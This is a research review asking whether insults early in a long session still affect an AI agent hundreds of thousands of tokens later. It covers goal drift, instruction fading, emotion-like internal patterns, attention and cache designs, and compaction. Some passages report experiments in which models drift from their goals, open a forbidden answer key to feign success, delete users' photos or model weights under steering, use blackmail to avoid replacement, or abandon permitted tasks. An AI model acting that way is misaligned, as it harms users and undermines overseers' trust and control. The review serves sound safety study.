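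Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the models' poorer performance to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret incomplete requests, rather than to a lost ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer piecemeal requests as they would complete ones, and these models recovered 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. So the problem isn't built into attention, and developers may be able to train much of it away. *Found in Conversation* also reports that even frontier models still had the gap in May 2026.

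In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026, not the team that studied position bias) edited finished conversations of this kind. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by 0.22 when the model had to choose software commands and fell by 0.13 for programming, presumably because earlier drafts of code are useful. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the gain didn't come from shorter input.

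They then replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it, which captures both the reply's direct effect and any effect passed on through later replies. In 64% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one such change improved the result. Some of those conversations would have improved on a rerun without the edit. When the researchers compared edited with unedited reruns for one model, Qwen3-14B, the edit helped in 57 cases, hurt in 35 and made no difference in 127. The average gain was 0.085.

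Editing an early reply affected the result about as much as editing a recent one (the correlation with distance was −0.005). But each conversation had only about six earlier replies, each limited to 1,000 tokens, so even the earliest were a few thousand tokens back.

Li and colleagues also tried the attention-blocking comparison on Qwen3-14B. For some tasks, blocking attention to an old reply changed the outcome, but they couldn't establish whether blocking it for all later tokens had more effect than blocking it for only the final ones, so it is unclear whether the internal states of the text in between carried any of the old reply's influence.

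The same thing happens outside these artificial tasks. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that deleting earlier replies made six video models 2 to 12 points more accurate, and that wrong earlier replies pulled later answers towards the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real chats. In one, a user asked for code that groups data by one method, then later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that was right only for the first method, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code. In general, the models did about as well when one-sentence summaries replaced their earlier replies, which cut the context to roughly an eighth of its length.

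These results show that a model's own text can keep influencing it when it would do better to ignore that text. The effect of insults may not spread in the same way, because a mistaken formula is easier to copy than a timid tone.

### Goals in agents

An agent can act on a goal for hundreds of steps, far longer than a chat of a few replies. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a simulated investment fund to manage. In the most informative version, they told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then switch to its main goal of reducing carbon emissions. They measured goal drift partly by how much less it then invested in low-emission companies than an agent that had never pursued profit. If the comparison agent's share was 80% and this agent's was 60%, the drift on this measure was 0.2.

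Most agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted far less, and even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, it bought the right shares, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

Two simple explanations for the drift are that the instructions were getting further away and that the agent was continuing what it had been doing. To test the first, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This moved the instructions just as far back but gave the agent no behaviour to continue. Drift was much lower on seven of the eight measures.

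To test the second explanation, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. The agent did worse afterwards when the transcript contained more of these strings. This suggests that agents imitate their own past turns, but the test is strange because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade at all and automatically gets the maximum drift score. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

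Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of messages urging them to abandon their goal. But when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 stayed reliable in every version of the experiment.

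Their goal-reversal test is the clearest case of relay in this literature. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then replaced the profit goal in its original instructions with an order to minimise emissions, and let the agent continue. The old goal now remained only in the record of what the agent had done and said. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

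The old instruction can't have caused this directly, because it no longer existed. The user's messages in the second phase urged the agents towards profit, which may have contributed, but both models had resisted such pressure in the first experiment. The insults could work the same way, in that an agent that has worked timidly for hundreds of steps might continue to do so even if the message that made it timid were deleted.

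Drift also depends on what the model was already inclined to do. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents broke their instructions more often over time, but mainly when the instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy. A user's hostility might likewise have more effect on behaviour that training already favours, such as apologising, than on behaviour it discourages.

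### Fading instructions and personas

An instruction at the start of a conversation is also an old event. If models gradually stop following such instructions, that could be evidence that text loses its influence as it gets older, and the insults should then lose their influence too.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) supports this reading. In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, the attention weight on the opening instructions dropped sharply at the start of each new turn and stayed fairly level within turns. Dilution alone would produce a smoother decline, so new turns seem to matter as well as length. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites several studies in which models became worse at following instructions or keeping to an assigned character as conversations went on, in one case within eight rounds.

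*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked at internal activity instead, and found a direction in three open models' activations that distinguishes the usual helpful assistant from other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when discussing code but moved away from it when discussing the user's emotional troubles or whether AI is conscious. The latest user message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on that message rather than on its earlier position.

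If the same were true of hostility, an agent would recover as soon as the user became polite. But the researchers note that the latest message is itself a product of the conversation. The analysis also didn't measure how much the earlier messages would add. A small effect could persist unnoticed among these large swings.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real coding sessions, including one with 9,643 agent steps. They copied each session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but name Python after a stretch of coding. They compared the sessions with meaningless filler of the same length, which rules out length as the cause. Of 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 on a three-point scale.

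The models were apparently responding to the kind of text in their context rather than showing a lasting effect of particular events in the session. The shift was already there at the first checkpoint and didn't build up. Shuffled text from real sessions, or text from an unrelated session, had a similar effect. An experiment on insults needs the same control, with abuse from someone else's session replacing the original.

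The size of the shift is also uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judging model found an average shift of 0.165 in Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. The shift also varies a lot between newer models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

### Does recent text win?

In experiments with agents, instructions seem to lose influence because of competing text rather than age. When Arike and colleagues put only filler between the instructions and the decision, the instructions mostly kept their influence. They lost it when the text in between showed the agent doing something else. Fading instructions alone would fit the view that recent text simply has more influence than old text, but these results don't.

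Models sometimes recall older text better than newer text. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models long lists that repeatedly changed the value of each of 46 categories. For example, "visual art" might first be impressionism and later baroque. With 50 values per category, the models named the first one correctly 96% of the time. With 300, they named the first correctly 25% of the time and the latest only 3%. More than half of the errors about the latest value were earlier values from the same category. *Unable to Forget* (2025) had already found that models mistakenly give outdated values more often as updates accumulate.

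Part of the failure may come from text that some models never received, since their windows held about 8,000 tokens and a list of 13,800 entries doesn't fit. The bias also varies between models. Claude 4.5 Opus did almost as well with the latest values as with the first, while the reasoning model o1 was excellent at the first and poor at the latest.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested whether eight open models use an old statement after the user has replaced it. The tests used short dialogues about booking a hotel or a restaurant. Blocking later text from attending to the place where the user had stated a detail cut accuracy from around 50% to a little over 20%, while blocking other text of the same length had almost no effect. So the models were still using the original words several turns later.

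When the user changed a detail, the old statement's effect on the model's preference between the two values fell to a little under half of what it had been. Four turns after the change, four models depended about equally on the old and new statements, and the other four depended more on the old one. An apology from an abusive user might similarly reduce the influence of the insults without cancelling it.

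The models' internal activity also suggests which information is carried forward most easily. Just before the model acted, the researchers could read from its activations which kinds of detail the user had specified, but rarely the details themselves. The details were still easy to read from the activations at the point where the user had stated them. This fits the theoretical prediction that a crude fact is easier to carry forward than an exact record.

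Old text can therefore keep its influence when nothing contradicts it, and sometimes when something does. The insults compete with the hundreds of calm messages that follow them. None of these experiments tests whether one vivid event keeps its influence against that much contrary evidence.

### One example or a hundred

How often something happens should matter as well. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats each example in the context as evidence for one way of behaving over another. If every example counted equally, the logarithm of the odds would rise in proportion to the number of examples, N. Instead it rises in proportion to

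N^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. The chance of the behaviour then follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, rises steeply and levels off.

For example, suppose α = 0.5 and the log odds start at −5 and rise by half the square root of N.

| Examples in the context | Chance of the behaviour |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
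| 25 | 8% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 225 | 92% |
| 400 | 99% |

On this curve, a single example has almost no effect, but a hundred change the behaviour completely. As with dilution, one outburst would have little effect unless the agent's own timid replies added more examples.

The formula has no term for distance, so it gives a hundred examples the same weight whether they are recent or 800,000 tokens old. The high ATLAS scores for learning from examples don't show whether distant examples have as much effect as recent ones, because those inputs had examples right up to the end. The formula as it stands also doesn't cover what happens when later examples contradict earlier ones.

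### How far these experiments are from a million tokens

| Study | Longest context | Share of a million tokens |
|---|---|---:|
| *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* | 4,096 tokens | 0.4% |
| Li and colleagues | About six replies of up to 1,000 tokens in most tasks | Under 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | About 30,000 characters in the main tests, or 7,500 tokens | 0.8% |
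| Laban and Hayashi | Tens of thousands of tokens in one task, far fewer in the rest | Under 10% |
| Menon and colleagues | 52 steps, perhaps 73,000 tokens | 7% |
| Chattaraj and Raj | 13,800 list entries, perhaps 100,000 tokens | 10% |
| Arike and colleagues | Just over 100,000 tokens | 10% |
| Geng and colleagues | 80,000 words, about 107,000 tokens | 11% |

The estimate for Menon and colleagues assumes that their steps were as long as those in the original trading experiment. Ding and colleagues repeated some measurements with untruncated sessions and found the same pattern.

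The experiments' shorter contexts may not be a great obstacle to drawing conclusions about direct reading, since the best models can find and copy a passage from almost anywhere in a million tokens when asked. For relay, the number of replies matters more than the number of tokens, and the experiments fall just as far short on replies. Geng and colleagues used ten rounds of conversation, while the agent in the insults case takes 550 to 750 steps.

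Suppose each reply keeps 99% of the previous reply's effect. After ten replies, 90% of the effect is left, but after 600 only 0.2% is. If each reply keeps 99.9%, then 99% is left after ten replies and 55% after 600. A ten-round experiment would need to distinguish 90% from 99% to show whether the effect will vanish or last, and 60 questions are too few for that. This calculation is simplified. A model reads many of its earlier replies at once, so the effect might level off instead of shrinking at a constant rate. Testing this would require running the agent for hundreds of steps after the event, running it equally long without the event, and measuring both runs along the way.

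## Experiments with hostile or discouraging treatment

Insults and repeated rejection can change how a model writes, whether it keeps working and whether it follows rules. Researchers have mostly measured these effects in the model's next reply. In the experiments below, the longest neutral gap between the mistreatment and the measurement is one unrelated question and its answer, so none of them tests whether the effects last through hundreds of thousands of tokens of neutral text.

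### Rude questions and distressing stories

The simplest experiments put the rudeness in the same message as the task. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. ChatGPT-4o got 80.8% right when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions in 50. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), by contrast, GPT, Gemini and Llama models scored lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in five, though Gemini's accuracy barely changed.

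*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, tested GPT-4 with eight levels of politeness. Accuracy ranged from 73.86% to 79.09%, and the lowest and highest scores came from neighbouring levels, which looks more like sensitivity to exact wording than an effect of rudeness. If rudeness has so little consistent effect on accuracy in the same message, it is unlikely to have much effect 880,000 tokens later. But these tests measured only accuracy, so they would have missed a change in tone or willingness.

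Distressing text has clearer effects. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe things that made them anxious, then put a description directly before each item (such as "I feel agonized over my problems") of an anxiety questionnaire. The models' scores shifted as expected. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models long stories about bullying, betrayal and unfair institutions, and tested them on moral questions with known answers. Average accuracy fell by 12 to 31%, and first-person stories had more effect than third-person ones.

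Nobody in those stories mistreats the model. The researchers suggest that models tend to give answers that fit the outlook of the text they have just read, which would explain the fall without assuming anything like distress. The same tendency may explain why Geng and colleagues' models changed their political answers after reading partisan essays.

### Repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer, in conversations of three to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Another model rated the replies from 0 to 10, where 10 meant an incoherent breakdown.

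The average score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored at least 5, and one reply read "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Google's Gemini models also became self-critical. In every other model family, fewer than 1% of conversations scored at least 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at worst wrote an occasional "ugh" while doing arithmetic.

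In an experiment that bears on relay, Soligo and colleagues took some of Gemma's most distressed replies, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had several models continue them. No model recovered reliably. The researchers had also trained a calmer Gemma, which reduced high-scoring replies in their ordinary tests from 35% to 0.3%, but even this version wrote strongly distressed text in 38% of its continuations. The training mostly kept the model from becoming distressed, but it was much less effective when a reply was already distressed. Because each continuation was part of the same reply, the experiment doesn't show whether the distress would last after a change of subject.

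Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also used Gemma 3 27B, but they changed the subject partway through. In one setting, they rejected the model's answers to ordinary requests four times, and its frustration score reached 4.58, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without the rejections. When they then asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator, the score fell to nearly zero.

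The model's scores on a questionnaire about negative emotions stayed elevated after the refrigerator question. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so it couldn't affect the main one. But the model may have formed its answers only when asked, with no lasting change in between.

To test whether rejection affects the model's actions, the researchers gave it seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave, for instance by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after neutral replies and 65% of the time after rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

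This could be explained without frustration, because seven rejections are also evidence to the model that its own reasoning isn't working, which makes an answer key more useful. However, internal readings of frustration and desperation, taken just before each opportunity, did predict misbehaviour. A reading one standard deviation higher was associated with about 31% higher odds. Frustration visible in the model's wording did not predict misbehaviour. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern did not increase misbehaviour, but the researchers strengthened it only slightly.

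The effect also didn't carry over to correcting errors in arithmetic, where the model did no worse after rejection. Correcting errors is more like making a routine database change than opening an answer key is, so this result is evidence against a broad effect on the agent's work.

### Abuse and the end of a conversation

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 on harmless tasks such as debugging and planning. Over five turns, a user went from a polite request to frustration, an insult, personal abuse and then sustained abuse. Each model went through 48 of these conversations, in English and Chinese.

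The same abuse can lead one model to quit, another to wait for something like an apology, and a third to keep working. By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the work over, with no offer to resume, in 24 of the 48 conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 15. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 never did this. Both offered further help in all 48 of their final replies, but Opus did some of the task in only eight of those replies and Fable in seven. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44 conversations.

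In four conversations, a model declared the work over on the fourth turn and the user sent more abuse anyway. The model repeated its declaration in only one of them, though four cases are very few. The researchers also never followed the abuse with a calm request, which would have taken only one more message, so we don't know whether Claude Fable 5 would have gone straight back to work.

The abuse itself may have made models more likely to declare the work over. On the same tasks, they did so in 11 of 96 conversations with abusive users and one of 64 with users who were repeatedly frustrated but not insulting. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of messages also differed in other ways.

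Hostility tends to become more common as real chats go on. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with at least twelve user turns, insults and threats appeared in 0.53% of second turns and 1.25% of twelfth turns. A single outburst followed by hundreds of civil messages is a useful experimental setup, but recurring abuse may matter more in practice.

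Some Claude models can do more than announce that they are leaving. In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat products, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) gives three findings from tests of Opus 4 before its release:

- It strongly preferred not to take part in harmful tasks.
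- It showed a pattern of apparent distress with real users who sought harmful content.
- It tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could.

These behaviours mostly appeared when a user persisted with harmful requests or abuse after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect the conversation. The findings therefore mix mistreatment of the model with harmful requests, such as requests for help with terrorism. All three findings concern what Claude did while the requests or abuse continued, so they don't show that it would treat a user differently after the user had calmed down.

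The feature gives Claude little opportunity to act on a grudge. Claude may use it only as a last resort, and the user can immediately open a new chat. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. The new branch no longer contains the abuse or the replies that followed it, much like a deletion test, which removes an event and reruns everything after it.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in games

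A grudge should be easy to see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score for that round, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player with a grudge would keep defecting long after its opponent had started to cooperate.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) matched language models against 240 well-known strategies. The models tended to start by cooperating and to retaliate against defection, but they were also generous. When an opponent changed strategy partway through, the models adjusted within a few rounds.

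This is evidence that models don't automatically hold grudges, but it is not strong evidence about how they would treat users. The game rewards a player for responding to what its opponent is doing now, while an agent gets no such reward for forgiving a user. A round of the game can also take very little text.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies apologies in the same game, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Each scenario stands alone rather than being part of a continuing game, so the study can measure how a model responds to a described betrayal and apology, but not whether the betrayal still affects its choices fifty rounds later.

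### How far the longest gap reaches

| Study | Treatment | Text between treatment and measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar | Rude wording | None, since both are in one message |
| Soligo and colleagues | Two to seven rejections | None |
| Guey and colleagues | Four increasingly hostile messages | None |
| Jhaveri and colleagues, misbehaviour | Seven rejections | None |
| Jhaveri and colleagues, tone | Four to seven rejections | One unrelated question |
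| Jhaveri and colleagues, questionnaire | Four to seven rejections | One unrelated question and its answer |

Jhaveri and colleagues capped replies at 4,096 tokens, so their longest gap can't be much longer than that. This is less than half a percent of the 880,000 tokens between the insults at token 20,000 and the agent at token 900,000.

Gemma was the least stable model in Soligo and colleagues' tests, yet even its wording quickly returned to normal after one neutral question. A steadier model therefore seems unlikely to keep up an apologetic tone for hundreds of steps. However, with 12 scenarios per setting, the experiment could easily miss a small remaining effect. The neutral question, about a refrigerator, also changed the subject completely, whereas the agent in the insults case goes on working for the same user on the same code.

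### Internal responses to insults

A model's internal activity may stay changed after its wording returns to normal. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction (a pattern of activity whose strength they could measure) that distinguishes descriptions of pain from other text. They averaged each model's activity over 100 sentences about pain, including grief and humiliation, subtracted the average over 100 control sentences, and then removed patterns that were already prominent in the controls. This gave a usable direction in all 25 open models they tried.

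Next, they measured its strength at the end of 420 short conversations, just before the model would reply. The figures below are averages over the 25 models, in standard deviations from the mean of all the conversations.

| Conversation | Strength of the pain direction |
|---|---:|
| The user gaslights the model | +0.85 |
| The user repeatedly rejects its work | +0.72 |
| The user is angry and insults it | +0.64 |
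| The user threatens to shut it down | +0.23 |
| Ordinary conversation | −0.35 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 |

To check whether the direction was only responding to hostile words, the researchers rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users aimed the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The direction's strength was still higher than in the neutral conversations, but by only about half as much as before. So the target of the insults matters, but the wording may account for much of the remaining difference.

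When the direction was artificially added to their activity, fine-tuned Qwen models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without the addition. The experiments show that insults strengthen the direction and that a large artificial increase changes choices, but not that insults make a model more dangerous. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that text that strengthened the direction naturally never led the model to choose the harmful option.

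### Self-reports, role-play and imitation

A model may act differently even when it reports nothing wrong. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added the same pain direction to three open models during neutral tasks and then asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. But when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the pain direction made it delete the photographs at least 80% of the time.

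Models' self-ratings can also change without closely tracking their internal activity. In *Don't Ask* (2026), eight models rated themselves on four scales over ten turns. Their ratings rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points out of 9, but mostly did not follow the corresponding internal readings. Only the wellbeing ratings followed them consistently, and only weakly. This ordinary drift is another reason to compare a conversation containing an insult with a neutral one of the same length.

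*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ren and colleagues put pairs of ready-made transcripts into the contexts of 56 models. The models had not taken part in these conversations, but the researchers formatted each transcript as if the model had been the assistant, then asked for a preference. A preference against the abusive transcript might only reflect a judgement that the conversation was unpleasant, which any reader could make.

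Models may also be imitating the human dialogue they learn from, in which people who are insulted often apologise or withdraw. Soligo and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the finished assistants built on them. Given the same opening words of a reply, the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts of distress. Further training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. So models probably learn the behaviour from human text, and later training largely determines how much of it users see. The researchers leave open whether the distress is an internal state, deliberate role-play or a learned pattern.

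The model could have an attitude, in the sense of a measurable tendency, under any of these explanations, but they differ in how long it should last. If the model is playing a humiliated assistant, it should stop when the text no longer supports that role, such as after hundreds of calm messages and passing tests. If it is imitating people who hold grudges, a reminder of the old quarrel might be enough to bring the behaviour back.

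### A lasting state or one rebuilt when needed

Anthropic's most direct study of this question, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of a lasting emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It identified patterns in the model for 171 emotion concepts, and these patterns affect behaviour. For example, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common in a test scenario where the model could use it to avoid being replaced. But the patterns mainly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current text and what would come next, rather than staying active to represent how a character felt throughout a conversation.

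The team then looked for a persistent state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. When the character discussed a neutral topic, the classifier picked the correct one of 15 emotions 39% of the time, compared with 7% expected by chance. But on ordinary documents the classifier responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that a lasting state, if one exists, may take a form their method can't detect, or may be implicit in the keys and values of earlier text, which the model can retrieve through attention when needed.

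Another of their tests shows what such recall might look like. The model read about two people who felt different emotions, then a sentence that referred to both. When the text returned to one of them, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active again in its later layers, while the other person's stayed low.

Emotional context can also carry over briefly without a reminder. In two versions of a prompt, a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The difference between the versions shrank but persisted through the sentence or two about the party, then became large again just before the model's reply.

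Ferrara's experiment is better evidence that internal states can pass on information that the wording doesn't contain. In one version, the researcher added the pain direction only while the model processed a task and a fixed answer, so the text was identical with and without it. After some extra training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models could name the condition correctly on every new task. Nothing was altering their activity as they wrote the report, so the information must have come through the internal states of the earlier text, which a transcript doesn't show. Without the extra training, though, the models did not use that information in their reports, and an artificial signal may be much stronger than anything an insult produces.

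*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a related objection to Anthropic's term "functional emotions". In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation together, whereas Claude's patterns change its output without that wider reorganisation. A frightened animal also stays on guard after the threat has gone, and no one has found anything comparable in Claude so far.

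*The Assistant Axis* found that models' general manner also seems to depend heavily on recent text. Ding and colleagues restored a model's usual manner after a long coding session by inserting one short exchange, and the effect did not detectably fade over the stretch they tested. Their control exchanges suggested that the particular wording may not matter much, so an ordinary change of subject might have some of the same effect.

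If a grievance were a lasting state rather than a rebuilt one, it would affect the agent's work whether or not anything reminded the agent of the insults. It could, for example, lead the agent to write a shorter explanation of a database change at token 900,000. To do so, it would have to persist through hundreds of steps of tool output. Researchers should also be able to detect it in the agent's internal activity during unrelated work.

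A grievance that the model rebuilds from the old text would not show during the database change, but it could return if the user mentioned the broken fix, became rude again or asked what the agent thought of working together. The model would only need to find the old text when something points to it, which the best models already do well at this distance. Experimenters would therefore need two kinds of request at token 900,000, one unrelated to the quarrel and one that touches on it. If they used only the unrelated request, they could wrongly conclude that the insults no longer had any effect.

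The evidence so far, mostly from short texts, favours the view that a model rebuilds a grievance from the text available to it. The one internal reading from deep in a long session is consistent with this. During a coding task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work left, so the trigger was in the text it was writing at that moment. A rebuilt grievance can return only while the insults, the replies to them or some record of them remain available to the model.

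## Technical documentation: what long-running systems keep of old text

How much of the insults is still available at token 900,000 depends on the model and its harness. The model's attention design determines how much information about each old token stays in the cache and how new tokens access it. The harness determines whether the old text stays in the context window and, if not, what replaces it.

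### What different kinds of attention keep

With full attention, each new token can attend to every earlier one, but the key-value cache becomes very large. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) calculates its size for Llama 1 65B, a 2023 model. Each of the model's 80 layers stores 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, so a million tokens would need more than 2.5 terabytes. Designers have found several ways to store less, and most recent long-context models combine them.

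A layer with a *sliding window* uses only the most recent tokens and discards the rest. Stacked layers reach somewhat further back because each one passes on information from the layer below. Forty layers with windows of 128 tokens could in principle reach back 5,120 tokens, which is still far short of the insults.

With *sparse selection*, the model keeps the old tokens but reads only a few at each step. A token it doesn't select contributes nothing to that step, though the model may select it at the next one.

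A *compressed cache* merges neighbouring tokens into one stored entry. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the DeepSeek-V4 family of open models, from 2026, uses learned weights to merge four tokens at a time in some layers. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes 20 layers in the smaller V4-Flash that read a coarser cache, with one entry per 128 tokens. The hundred tokens of insults would take up one such entry or parts of two, mixed with the text just before and after. Their exact wording would be hard to recover from that, but the fact that someone was angry might still be recoverable.

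*Recurrent layers* hold a state of fixed size that changes with each new token, and they keep no separate record of any token. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, are recurrent. The dimensions it lists imply that the 48 states together hold about 38 million numbers, as many as the other 16 layers store for 1,150 tokens. Any trace of the insults in those states would have to survive 880,000 further updates, but the 16 full-attention layers could still access the original words. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which accepts a million tokens, also mixes recurrent layers with attention, according to *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*.

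### One design in detail: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek publishes its designs in enough detail to follow a token from one of the insults through the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model released in September, describes 40 layers and a million-token context window. All 40 layers read the last 128 tokens, and all but the first two also read a selection from the whole context.

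| Layers | What they store of a token from far back | What a new token reads at token 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing | Only the last 128 tokens |
| 3–20 | Half an entry in each of three caches, since two tokens share an entry | 512 of 450,000 entries |
| 21–24 | One entry | 512 of 900,000 entries |
| 25–40 | The same entry, shared with layers 21–24 | 512 entries from a shortlist of up to 16,384 |

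Each old token therefore takes up two and a half entries. An entry consists of 512 numbers stored in four bits each, plus a shorter key used only for selection. With the scaling factors that four-bit storage needs, that comes to 356 bytes per entry, or 890 bytes per token, which matches DeepSeek's figure. A million tokens fit in 890 megabytes. (The model stores the last 128 tokens more precisely, in eight bits, because they proved more sensitive to rounding.)

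A small component called an indexer scores the stored entries against the current token and selects the 512 highest-scoring ones to read. In layers 3 to 20, one layer in every six makes this selection and the next five reuse it. Layer 21 scores all 900,000 positions and selects its own 512. It also groups the positions into blocks of eight, ranks each block by its highest-scoring position, and keeps the top 2,048 blocks as a shortlist. In layers 25 to 40, one layer in every four makes a new selection from that shortlist.

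That makes eight selections per new token, three covering up to 1,024 old tokens each and five covering up to 512 each, so a new token can draw on at most 5,632 old tokens, or 0.6% of the context. The model makes new selections for each token, so a long reply can draw on much more of the old text than a single token can.

With selection, old text can have a large direct influence, but only if it is among the 512 tokens selected. With full attention and a score gap of 2, the hundred tokens of insults get 0.08% of a head's weight. If a layer in the second half of V4.1-Flash selected all hundred, they would share that weight with only 412 other selected tokens and the last 128, and the same gap would give them about 58%. Their actual share would probably be lower, because the other selected tokens also scored well and the gap would be smaller. If the layer selected none of the hundred, they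 would get zero.

Nothing about a request to change a database would obviously lead the indexer to select the insults. All 64 attention heads in a layer share one selection, so even a head that responds strongly to hostile language can't attend to the insults unless the indexer selects them. DeepSeek doesn't report which kinds of old text the indexer tends to select.

DeepSeek keeps the cache entries for the whole context for at least 72 hours, so a user can return the next morning and continue with them intact. But the states for the last 128 tokens expire after minutes. The software then rebuilds them approximately by reprocessing only those 128 tokens, which DeepSeek found barely affects the quality of responses. As a result, the same transcript can produce slightly different internal states depending on where the server resumed. In a deletion test on such a system, both versions should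 therefore resume at the same place.

On 2 December 2026, Subquadratic announced SubQ Savant, a model with a window of four million tokens. Subquadratic says the model selects which positions to read by their content, can reach information anywhere in the input, and does the same amount of computation per token at any input length. The last two claims can both be true only if each token reads a smaller fraction of the input as the input grows. So this model could also reach the insults, but it would read them only if it selected their positions.

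### How compaction works

Attention design matters only for text that is still in the window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how harnesses usually make room:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the window.
2. Some harnesses first clear old tool results. They keep the name of each command and replace its output with a short placeholder.
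3. At the threshold, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far.
4. The harness starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also carry over recent messages word for word.
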